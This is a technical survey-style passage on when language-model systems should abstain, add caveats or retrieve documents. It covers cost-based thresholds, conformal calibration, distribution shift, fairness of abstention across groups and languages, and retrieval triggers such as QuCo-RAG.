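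The researchers would then fit the same logistic regression eight times, once for each subset of the three signals, including the empty set. Every version would also include sequence probability and answer length. All eight are necessary because signals can overlap. Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.70, adding either distance or disagreement raises it to 0.74, and adding both raises it to 0.745. Removing either one from the model with both lowers the AUROC by only 0.005, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers it by 0.045.

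The results should include AUROC or PRR within each dataset as well as over the pooled data. A second round would leave out one dataset at a time. The test also needs to be large, because even with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.011. Differences the size of Zhang and colleagues' gain on TriviaQA would then be hard to distinguish from chance without comparing the scores answer by answer. Shuffling one signal's values among the answers would show how much the regression can appear to improve from an input that carries no information.

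## Choosing a threshold, and keeping it valid when inputs change

A combined score ranks answers by how suspect they are. An operator still has to choose the threshold at which the system abstains, and the right threshold depends on how much harm errors and refusals cause.

### Chow's rule and a third option

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. If a wrong answer costs $C$, an abstention costs $A$ and a right answer costs nothing, then answering has an expected cost of $pC$. The system should abstain when this exceeds the cost of abstaining:

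$$pC > A, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{A}{C}.$$

This is Chow's rule. With $C = 10$ and $A = 4$, the system abstains when the probability of error is above 0.4. The decision depends only on which side of 0.4 this probability falls, so *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds methods that never estimate its exact value.

A third action is to answer with a caveat. Suppose a caveat adds a loss of 0.5, because it makes a right answer less useful, and halves the harm of a wrong one. Its expected loss is $0.5 + 5p$. A plain answer has a lower expected loss when $10p < 0.5 + 5p$, or $p < 0.1$. Abstaining has a lower expected loss when $4 < 0.5 + 5p$, or $p > 0.7$.

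| Probability of error | Plain answer | Answer with caveat | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | Plain answer |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Caveat |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | Caveat |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 | Abstain |

The caveat replaces plain answers when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.4, and abstentions when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7. How much it helps depends on how readers react to it. If it reduced the harm of an error by only 10%, its expected loss would be $0.5 + 9p$, and one of the other two actions would always have a lower loss. With these values, a caveat is worth using only if it removes more than an eighth of the harm.

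Stating the abstention rule in the prompt and letting the model apply it is unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which models abstained more as the stated threshold rose but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. In another study, the instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem.

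### Turning a score into a probability

Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the answers given a 30% chance of error should be wrong. A Mahalanobis distance of 300 or a count of 12 documents is not a probability, and the model's own confidence may not be calibrated either. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice.

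Held-out answers with grades provide the conversion. The operator sorts them by score, divides them into bands and measures the error rate in each. Here is an invented example with 500 answers:

| Distance (RMD) | Wrong answers | Estimated probability of error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −50 | 6 of 100 | 6% | Plain answer |
| −50 to 0 | 15 of 100 | 13% | Caveat |
| 0 to 50 | 11 of 100 | 13% | Caveat |
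| 50 to 100 | 34 of 100 | 34% | Caveat |
| Above 100 | 72 of 100 | 72% | Abstain |

The second band has more errors than the third, probably by chance, so the table pools them. Isotonic regression does this automatically by fitting the best curve that never falls as the score rises. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve and needs fewer examples. Separate bands work better than either method when errors are more common at both low and high values of a signal, as with answer frequency.

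With 100 answers in a band, the estimates are rough. The 95% range for the last band is about 62% to 80%, which includes the 70% boundary. But choosing the wrong action near a boundary adds little expected loss. If the true probability were 65%, the expected loss would be 4 for abstaining and 3.75 for answering with a caveat.

Calibration cannot add information that the score lacks. If distance is unrelated to errors, every band has roughly the same error rate, and the rule chooses the same action for every question. The conversion from score to error rate also depends on the questions used to estimate it. At the same level of confidence, BERT was wrong far more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, so one table of error rates would not be accurate for both.

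### Conformal abstention

An operator who can't put a price on errors may prefer to set a limit on them. Even with well-calibrated scores, the error rate of a threshold chosen from a finite sample is a separate statistical problem, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Conformal methods address it without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to language models. In terms of an uncertainty score and a threshold $\tau$, it works as follows:

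1. The operator collects $n$ calibration questions, runs the model on them, grades the answers and computes the score of each.
2. For each possible $\tau$, the operator counts the wrong answers that the system would release. Call this number $k(\tau)$. Abstentions count as harmless.
3. The operator chooses the most lenient $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share of questions that get a wrong answer.

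4. The system answers a new question if its score is at most $\tau$ and abstains otherwise.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may release up to 99 wrong answers, which leaves room for the new question to be the 100th error in 1,000. If the new question were added to the calibration set, we could choose the most lenient threshold that releases at most 100 wrong answers among all 1,000. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those errors is at most 10%. The actual threshold is at least as strict, so the 10% limit holds for it too.

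The guarantee is that the chance of answering a new question wrongly is at most $\alpha$. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas risk is their share of the answers given. If the system above answers 600 of the 999 questions and gets 99 wrong, it meets the 10% limit, but its risk is 16.5%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability. A simple version for 95% confidence requires a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions. With 999 questions, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which reduces the permitted number of wrong answers from 99 to 61.

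The system can meet the limit even with a poor score, but it will abstain more often. As their score, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the number of sampled answers that agree, as judged by the model itself. In their tests with Gemini Pro, this score led to far fewer abstentions than log-probability on a dataset with long answers and about as many on TriviaQA.

The essential assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Thresholds are dependable when this holds. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on half of each test set and measured abstention on the other half, where the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

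### A bound on the share of right answers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim to limit risk itself. They first choose $\tau$ so that the system answers a share $1-\alpha$ of questions. Here $\alpha$ is the abstention rate. If the model got $c$ of $n$ calibration questions right, and the threshold keeps at least a share $1-\beta$ of right answers, Bayes' rule gives

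$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

Suppose the model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the system releases 500 answers, including 80% of the correct ones. Then 400 of the 500 released answers are correct, and the bound is just under 80%.

The derivation uses $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy, but $c/n is only an estimate from a sample. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of this estimate is 5 percentage points. The bound is therefore a good approximation for large calibration sets, but not a strict guarantee.

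The score comes from the movement of embeddings through the network. At each layer, Xu and colleagues measure how much the feed-forward blocks, which researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge, contribute to the embedding and how far the embedding turns. They also measure its angle to the average embeddings of right and wrong answers. For each token, they compute the Mahalanobis distance of these measurements from those of right answers and from those of wrong answers. A classifier combines the two distances with the token's probability, and a perplexity-style average gives the score for the whole answer. These are AUROCs for error prediction with Gemma-3-4B:

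| Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | Simple Questions | SciQ | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Relevance-weighted probability | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Token-level RMD, no regression | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

With this score, 75.0% of released answers were right on average across the six datasets, more than with any other score tested. The lead was sometimes small. For example, on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, this score had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for perplexity.

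Xu and colleagues call right answers "in-distribution" and wrong ones "out-of-distribution", so their score detects correctness rather than unfamiliarity. Their method also needs many graded answers, since they used half of each dataset as reference data and another 30% to train the classifier. They drew the calibration and test questions from the same dataset, so exchangeability held by design.

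### When the mix of questions changes

Outside an experiment, users' questions change. Suppose 90% of calibration questions are familiar and 10% unfamiliar. At the chosen threshold, the system gives wrong answers to 8% of the familiar questions and 28% of the unfamiliar ones. Ignoring the small correction for sample size, it just meets a limit of 10%:

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 28\% = 10\%.$$

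If unfamiliar questions rise to half of all questions, the system gives wrong answers to 18%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. An OOD signal should help here. Suppose adding distance to the score makes the system stricter on unfamiliar questions, so that at a new threshold it gives wrong answers to 9% of familiar questions and 19% of unfamiliar ones. The calibration average is still 10%, but after the shift it rises only to 14%. If both rates were 10%, the change in mix would have no effect on the average, so a signal makes the threshold more robust the closer it brings the two rates.

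Kamath and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 using BERT to extract answers from passages. Their error predictor, trained on SQuAD and one other dataset, beat BERT's own probability on mixtures that included a third. When they trained it on SQuAD questions alone, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, to 53.7%. Adding a second dataset helped most when it was similar to the third, for example when both used snippets from the web. When all questions came from a single source, the predictor had almost no advantage over BERT's own probability.

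These coverage figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy on the test mixture, which an operator couldn't find without grading test answers. The 80% is also an average over familiar and unfamiliar questions. When a threshold on BERT's probability gave 80% accuracy overall, about 92% of the released SQuAD answers were right, but only 58% of the other released answers were. The error predictor narrowed the difference slightly, to 89% and 60%. With either score, users who asked only unfamiliar questions would have received far more wrong answers than the target allowed.

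A shift can also make a system abstain needlessly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applied a threshold set on MMLU to ARC, another set of multiple-choice questions. Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold set on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered none. Thresholds set on Natural Questions also led to no answers on TriviaQA.

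Some thresholds transfer between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, another test of factual accuracy in long texts. Risk stayed broadly near its target, especially when the target was strict.

Another approach is to adjust the threshold continually, tightening it after errors and loosening it otherwise. This requires feedback on whether the answers were correct. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this approach on 16 transfers between datasets, with wrong answers limited to 10% of all questions. The system exceeded the limit in 9 to 12 of the transfers, depending on the size of the adjustments. Even when the method works, risk is roughly the limit divided by coverage. If a system answered 40% of questions, about 25% of its answers would be wrong.

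### Reweighting the calibration questions

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, the calibration set can be reweighted to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration example by

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of calibration inputs and $q$ that of new ones. In the example above, familiar questions get a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and unfamiliar ones $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted share of wrong answers at the old threshold is then 18%, the true rate after the shift, and the operator can tighten the threshold until it falls to 10%.

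The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on any given input does not. It also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar calibration questions are reweighted so that each group counts for half, the effective sample size is 360. If the calibration set has no questions of the new kind, reweighting cannot correct for the change in inputs.

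Large weights do less harm when they are rare. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds based on the largest weight are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though most weights are close to 1. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the average squared weight matters instead. If that average is finite, errors in the estimated score distribution shrink at the usual rate, halving with four times as much data. If it is infinite, they can shrink more slowly, and for one such distribution of weights, halving them takes roughly eight times as much data.

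For text, the operator must also estimate the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates them in embedding space, using a classifier trained to distinguish calibration questions from a batch of new, ungraded ones. Here the OOD signal determines how much each calibration question counts, while the model's confidence determines which answers to accept. The method also limits the weight of the new question, because a very large weight would force the method to accept every possible answer.

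Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on each of 17 subjects in turn and testing on each of the others. The system returned a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Without weights, every model fell well short on some of the 272 pairs of subjects, and several fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median for every model but made the sets somewhat larger. It did not restore a strict guarantee, because the theory allows a shortfall that grows with the difference between the confidence scores of calibration and new questions. An operator can't measure this difference without graded answers to the new questions.

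Estimated weights are a serious weakness when an operator also promises a minimum level of coverage. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that guarantee both low risk and enough coverage after a shift. It proves that no method can work in all cases if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, however much data is available. Of 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's method certified 583 with exact weights but only 8 with estimated ones. Neither version issued a false certificate. On a shift from SQuAD to questions about news articles, the method did not certify any threshold.

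### Similarity-distance-magnitude activations

Unfamiliarity can also enter the confidence score directly. A standard classifier turns its raw outputs $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum over all classes. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces this with

$$\text{SDM}_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}} .$$

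Similarity, $q$, is a count of training examples, starting with the one nearest the new input and moving outward. The count stops at the first example that the model misclassified or assigned to a different class from the new input. Distance, $d$, compares the gap between the new input and its nearest training example with the gaps seen in calibration. It falls from 1 for a very close match to 0 for an input further away than any calibration example. Magnitude is the raw output.

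If two classes have raw outputs of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.88. With $d = 0.8$, SDM gives it more than 0.999 if $q = 100$ but only 0.75 if $q = 0$. If $d = 0$, both classes get 0.5, whatever their raw outputs.

Schmaltz trained a small layer with this function on top of fixed language models and accepted predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. A stricter rule also requires enough similarity and sets a separate conformal threshold for each class. The film-review test matched the training data, while the social media posts and fact checks differed from it. These are the results for Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

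| Score | Film reviews: answered | Accuracy | Social media: answered | Accuracy | Fact checks: answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% | 97% | 84% |
| Trained layer, softmax | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% | 41% | 87% |
| SDM | 81% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 16% | 97% |
| SDM, stricter rule | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

SDM kept accuracy above 95% on the shifted data, where softmax did not, but only by abstaining on almost every input. Without abstention, the SDM model classified 88% of the social media posts correctly. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 4 for an abstention, answering every post gives an average penalty of 1.2, while answering only 2% of them gives about 3.9. Abstaining this often is better than answering everything only if the penalty for an error is more than about eight times the penalty for an abstention.

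The perfect score on fact checks covers only about 29 of 245 statements, so the true error rate could be as high as 10%. With the larger Mixtral model, SDM's accuracy on fact checks was 93%, below the target. All the tasks were yes-or-no classifications with thousands of labelled examples, so the results may not apply to open-ended answers.

### Who bears the abstentions

A threshold can meet its target on average and still serve some users badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of text and images. On MultiNLI, tightening the threshold until the system answered half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold became stricter, because the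 model was more confident in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones.

Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a group's mean margin is 1, requiring a confidence of at least 1 raises accuracy on the answered inputs from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Abstention therefore tends to widen existing differences in accuracy between groups. Models trained to be about equally accurate across groups did not show this problem, but training them requires knowing who belongs to which group.

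Later work supports the concern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to their disadvantage. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced overall error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

A threshold that works in one language may not work in another. Wen and colleagues report that abstention works very differently in widely used languages and in those with little training text. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a conformal threshold on a simple text classifier. It met its 90% coverage target on average but reached only 77.5% for Somali. Setting a separate threshold for each language, using 100 to 200 labelled examples, fixed this. Deciding in English whether to abstain and applying that decision to other languages is a poor substitute.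 In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), abstention decisions overlapped by 70.5% among three widely used languages but only 48.4% among three low-resource languages.

These studies mostly concern confidence, but distance and rarity could have a more direct effect, because they measure how well the data covers a language or subject. Suppose 10% of questions concern poorly documented subjects, and the model gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. Rejecting every question about those subjects cuts risk from 13% to 10% and leaves coverage at 90%, but the people who ask them get no answers, even though 60% of the answers would have been right.

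The refusals may not prevent errors. A question in Somali is likely to be far from an English reference set whether or not the model can answer it, and a search for an exact name will miss text that spells it differently or uses another script. If the model were equally accurate on both groups, the rule would refuse one group's questions without reducing risk. Grading some answers from each group would reveal this problem, which an average over all users could hide.

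Loosening the threshold for these users would expose them to more errors, but abstentions may also harm them more than other users if they have few other places to look. In the three-action example, raising the penalty for abstaining from 4 to 6 makes an answer with a caveat better than abstaining at every probability of error, because the penalty for the caveated answer never exceeds 5.5.

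## Using a warning signal to look things up or add a caveat

When a warning signal is high, a system can do something other than refuse to answer: search for relevant text and answer again, add a caveat, or ask what the user meant.

### Looking up rare subjects

Retrieval-augmented generation puts text from a search into the model's prompt. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues used a subject's page views to decide when to search. They set a separate threshold for each kind of question, such as who directed a film, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on development questions. The system added a Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt for subjects below the threshold and relied on the model alone for the rest.

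The best version of selective searching used GPT-3 and got 46.5% of PopQA questions right, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It also cut the cost of GPT-3 calls by as much as half. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are rare, it cut the cost by 15% with no loss of accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little because they needed a search for nearly every question.

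Searching selectively can beat searching every time because a search sometimes does harm. These are the shares of PopQA questions that GPT-3 got right with and without a retrieved paragraph:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without search | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 answered 34% of questions correctly without searching and 41% when it always searched. Searching only when it helped would have raised this to 51%. Searching also made some right answers wrong, mostly because the search results were poor. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 88% of the questions that searching corrected.

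Let $p$ be the chance that the model's own answer is wrong, $f$ the chance that a search fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Searching raises expected accuracy when $pf > (1-p)b$, or

$$p > \frac{b}{b+f}.$$

In the table, $b$ is 10/34 and $f$ is 17/66, so the system should search when the chance of error is above 53%, assuming $b$ and $f$ are the same for all questions. With a search that fixed 60% of wrong answers and made 5% of right ones wrong, the threshold would be 8%. Accuracy depends less on the warning signal as the search improves.

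Instructions can make misleading documents more harmful. *RAG-Stress* (2026) gave models relevant documents edited to support a particular wrong answer. On questions the models had answered correctly without documents, strict instructions raised the rate at which they adopted the planted answer by 14.0 percentage points in one comparison and 9.7 in another.

Later tests of popularity were less encouraging. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, trained classifiers to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should search, using page views or counts from a text collection. They tested 500 questions from each of six datasets, including these two:

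| Rule | Natural Questions: accuracy | Questions searched | TriviaQA: accuracy | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Always search | 49.6% | 100% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Page views | 49.8% | 92% | 63.2% | 15% |
| Corpus frequency | 49.8% | 96% | 63.2% | 4% |
| Perfect choice | 60.8% | 55% | 73.6% | 36% |

Both classifiers mostly matched whichever fixed rule suited the dataset. On the other four datasets, they triggered searches for 84% to 100% of questions, with accuracy close to that of always searching. Their advantage is that they need no extra model calls. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), a trigger based on the model's own uncertainty gave higher accuracy than the fixed rule of searching for every question.

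### Checking names against the training corpus

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, combined a rarity check on the question with a check on each sentence of the answer. They counted names in the 4-trillion-token training corpus of the OLMo-2 models, using the Infini-gram search engine. The method has these steps:

1. A small model lists the people, places and other entities in the question. If they occur fewer than 1,000 times on average, the system searches Wikipedia for the question and adds three passages to the prompt.
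2. The main model writes a sentence of its answer.
3. A small model breaks the sentence into triplets, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity.
4. If the two entities in any triplet never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, the system searches for the first entity and the relation. The main model then rewrites the sentence.

One question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the system searches and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. The model then invents a mother, Anna Żuławski. Her name and the director's never appear together in the corpus, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Leaving the suspect name out of the query matters, because another method, FLARE, retrieved irrelevant documents when it searched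 for a director the model had made up.

Min and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of two sets that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The best alternative is the strongest of the other methods tested, which include not searching at all.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA: no search | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no search | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG |
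|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

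On OLMo-2, QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 points. It also helped models with undisclosed training data, using the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in. Exact matching may exaggerate some of these gains. For GPT-4.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the lead was 4.6 points by exact match but only 1.0 by word overlap.

Min and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between training corpora. Another possible explanation is that searching for two names in 4 trillion tokens is a crude fact check, like Ni and colleagues' count of Wikipedia articles. Such a check can work on any model's answers, regardless of the model's training data.

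The method has practical limits. A local copy of the index takes up about 28 terabytes. Because the check searches for exact matches, it misses alternative names and raises false alarms. It also can't verify anything that happened after the corpus was collected.

### Which check accounts for the gain

Min and colleagues removed each check in turn, using OLMo-2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Version | Exact match | Searches per question |
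|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 32.7 | 2.61 |
| Sentence check only | 30.2 | 1.82 |
| Question check only | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| One search for every question | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| No search | 20.1 | 0 |

The sentence check contributes more. Removing it lowers the score by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the question check. The full method scored 31.5 in a separate run, so the 2.5-point drop is only about twice the difference between repeated runs.

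Exact match stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 as the rarity threshold rose from 1,000 to 10 million. This is only limited evidence that the choice of threshold doesn't matter, because about 75% of the questions already fall below 1,000 and a higher threshold can add searches only for the remaining quarter.

The paper also reports the model's accuracy without search in eight frequency bands, so we can estimate how well rarity predicts errors. Accuracy is 11% to 13% for entities that occur up to 50 times on average, and 23% to 30% in every band above that. Ranking questions by band gives an AUROC of about 0.60, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found for question counts. A single cutoff at 1,000 flags 77% of the questions the model gets wrong but also 69% of those it gets right, for an AUROC of 0.54. The question check predicts errors only slightly better than chance, even though using it alone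 raises exact match by 7.5 points over not searching.

To test the sentence check, Min and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers from each dataset and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The check had flagged 52% of those sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the false sentences it missed gave the wrong relation between two entities that do occur together. Min and colleagues did not measure how often the check flags true sentences, so the results don't show how well it separates true sentences from false ones.

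An optional extension also flags a sentence if its first entity, relation and second entity never appear in the corpus as one exact phrase. It raised detection to 81% and 77% and improved exact match by about 2 points, but increased searches by 39% to 51%. Many true facts never appear in that exact wording, so some of the extra detection may come just from flagging more sentences.

### Better answers without better error prediction

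A search can improve answers even if the system chooses when to search at random. Accuracy after retrieval also depends on the number of searches, the queries and the quality of the documents. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, separated these effects by also measuring how well each trigger identified questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong without searching. These are some of their results on 2WikiMultihopQA:

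| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | AUROC for error prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search for every question | 37.4% | 1.00 | – |
| Average token entropy | 37.8% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| SeaKR (internal states) | 39.8% | 2.44 | 0.37 |
| IRCoT (searches until it reaches an answer) | 45.4% | 4.38 | – |
| DRAGIN (token probabilities and attention) | 45.6% | 2.92 | 0.46 |

DRAGIN has the highest accuracy, although its trigger predicts errors slightly worse than guessing. IRCoT is almost as accurate and uses no uncertainty score. Both search repeatedly as the model reasons, which helps when a question requires several facts. Average entropy is the best error predictor in the table, but it barely improves on the accuracy of a single search, partly because it triggers a search for 93% of questions.

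Answer accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a trigger stops working on new kinds of question. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained triggers on one dataset and used them on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The triggers' ability to detect what the model did not know often fell further, and they tended to set off more searches.

QuCo-RAG needs a similar control. It differs from the methods it was compared with in how it writes queries as well as in when it searches, so we can't attribute its better results to the trigger alone. A fair test would keep the queries, documents and number of searches the same, and compare the corpus checks with a trigger that starts searches at random.

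### Wording a caveat

An operator can turn a score into a caveat by using graded answers to convert the score into a chance of error, then choosing a phrase that readers understand to mean about the same chance. If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance of being right, the word suits answers with a 30% chance of error. The rarity of a question's subject can justify only a general caveat about the whole answer, but a check on individual sentences can show which claim needs a caveat.

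The model can also choose the wording itself. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models' wording matches their internal uncertainty. For each claim $A_n$ in an answer, confidence is the degree to which 20 other sampled answers support it. A judge model rates how decisively the answer states the claim, from 0 to 1. With $N$ claims, the match is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{decisiveness}(A_n) - \text{confidence}(A_n)\right| .$$

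Suppose an answer states a politician's nationality and birth year, and the model's confidence is 1.0 in the nationality and 0.6 in the year. If the answer states both with full decisiveness, $F$ is 0.8. If it adds "possibly" to the year and the judge rates that claim's decisiveness at 0.5, $F$ rises to 0.95.

The final score averages $F$ evenly over confidence levels, so a model can't score well by being confident most of the time. Answers that are always fully decisive score about 0.5. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, sixteen models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 across ten datasets. They often stated claims with near-total decisiveness even when their sampled answers disagreed. Simply asking the models to express uncertainty raised the averages to only 0.50 to 0.62, even with the best wording chosen for each dataset.

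The MetaFaith method uses another model to write a more elaborate instruction. The most effective kind describes the model as good at recognizing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with this kind of instruction. It scored about 0.69 with the examples but not the description, so the examples account for much of the gain.

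A score of 0.75 doesn't show that a model's wording distinguishes reliable claims from doubtful ones, because wording that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would also score about 0.75. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better test of this, and it was weak for most models with the simpler prompts.

Liu and colleagues also found that two methods for improving confidence estimates made the wording match much worse. One of them, SAR, lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13. A quirk of the averaging may be partly responsible for such a low score, because even wording as mismatched as possible should average about 0.25 for answers with a single claim.

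Wording that matches a model's confidence can still mislead. If all 20 samples repeat the same false claim, the model scores well on the measure for stating it firmly. An outside signal, such as two names that never occur together, might then justify a caveat. The MetaFaith experiments did not test caveats based on embedding distance, adapter disagreement or training-data frequency.

### How readers respond

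A caveat reduces harm only if it changes what readers do. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made users more cautious, helped them judge credibility and improved the accuracy of people working with AI. In 83% of comparisons in their own evaluation, people preferred answers written with MetaFaith to answers written with a simple request to express uncertainty. But people might prefer an answer with a caveat without checking it more carefully.

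Suppose 100 answers carry a caveat and 34 of them are wrong. If readers check half of them at random and always find the truth, they make 50 checks and avoid 17 errors. If they instead ignore half the answers, they avoid the same 17 errors but lose 33 right answers. Researchers testing caveats therefore need to record what readers do with right and wrong answers separately.

### Asking the user or resolving the uncertainty

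A system can resolve some kinds of uncertainty. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* that refusing an answerable question wastes a chance to help. A system could search if it lacks documents, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and reason step by step if the problem is hard, but it is difficult to know which remedy to use.

They built a test of 650 cases, each with one of these three causes. The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the cause in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 49%. Always blaming ambiguity would have scored 38%. The models strongly favored that answer. Llama 3 70B recognized 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those that were too hard for the model. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the system retrieves a document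 about London. The model may then ask whether the user meant London instead of searching again, as it should.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, by contrast, models almost never asked for clarification. The instructions may explain the difference, since Liu, Peng and colleagues explicitly offered asking as one of three options.

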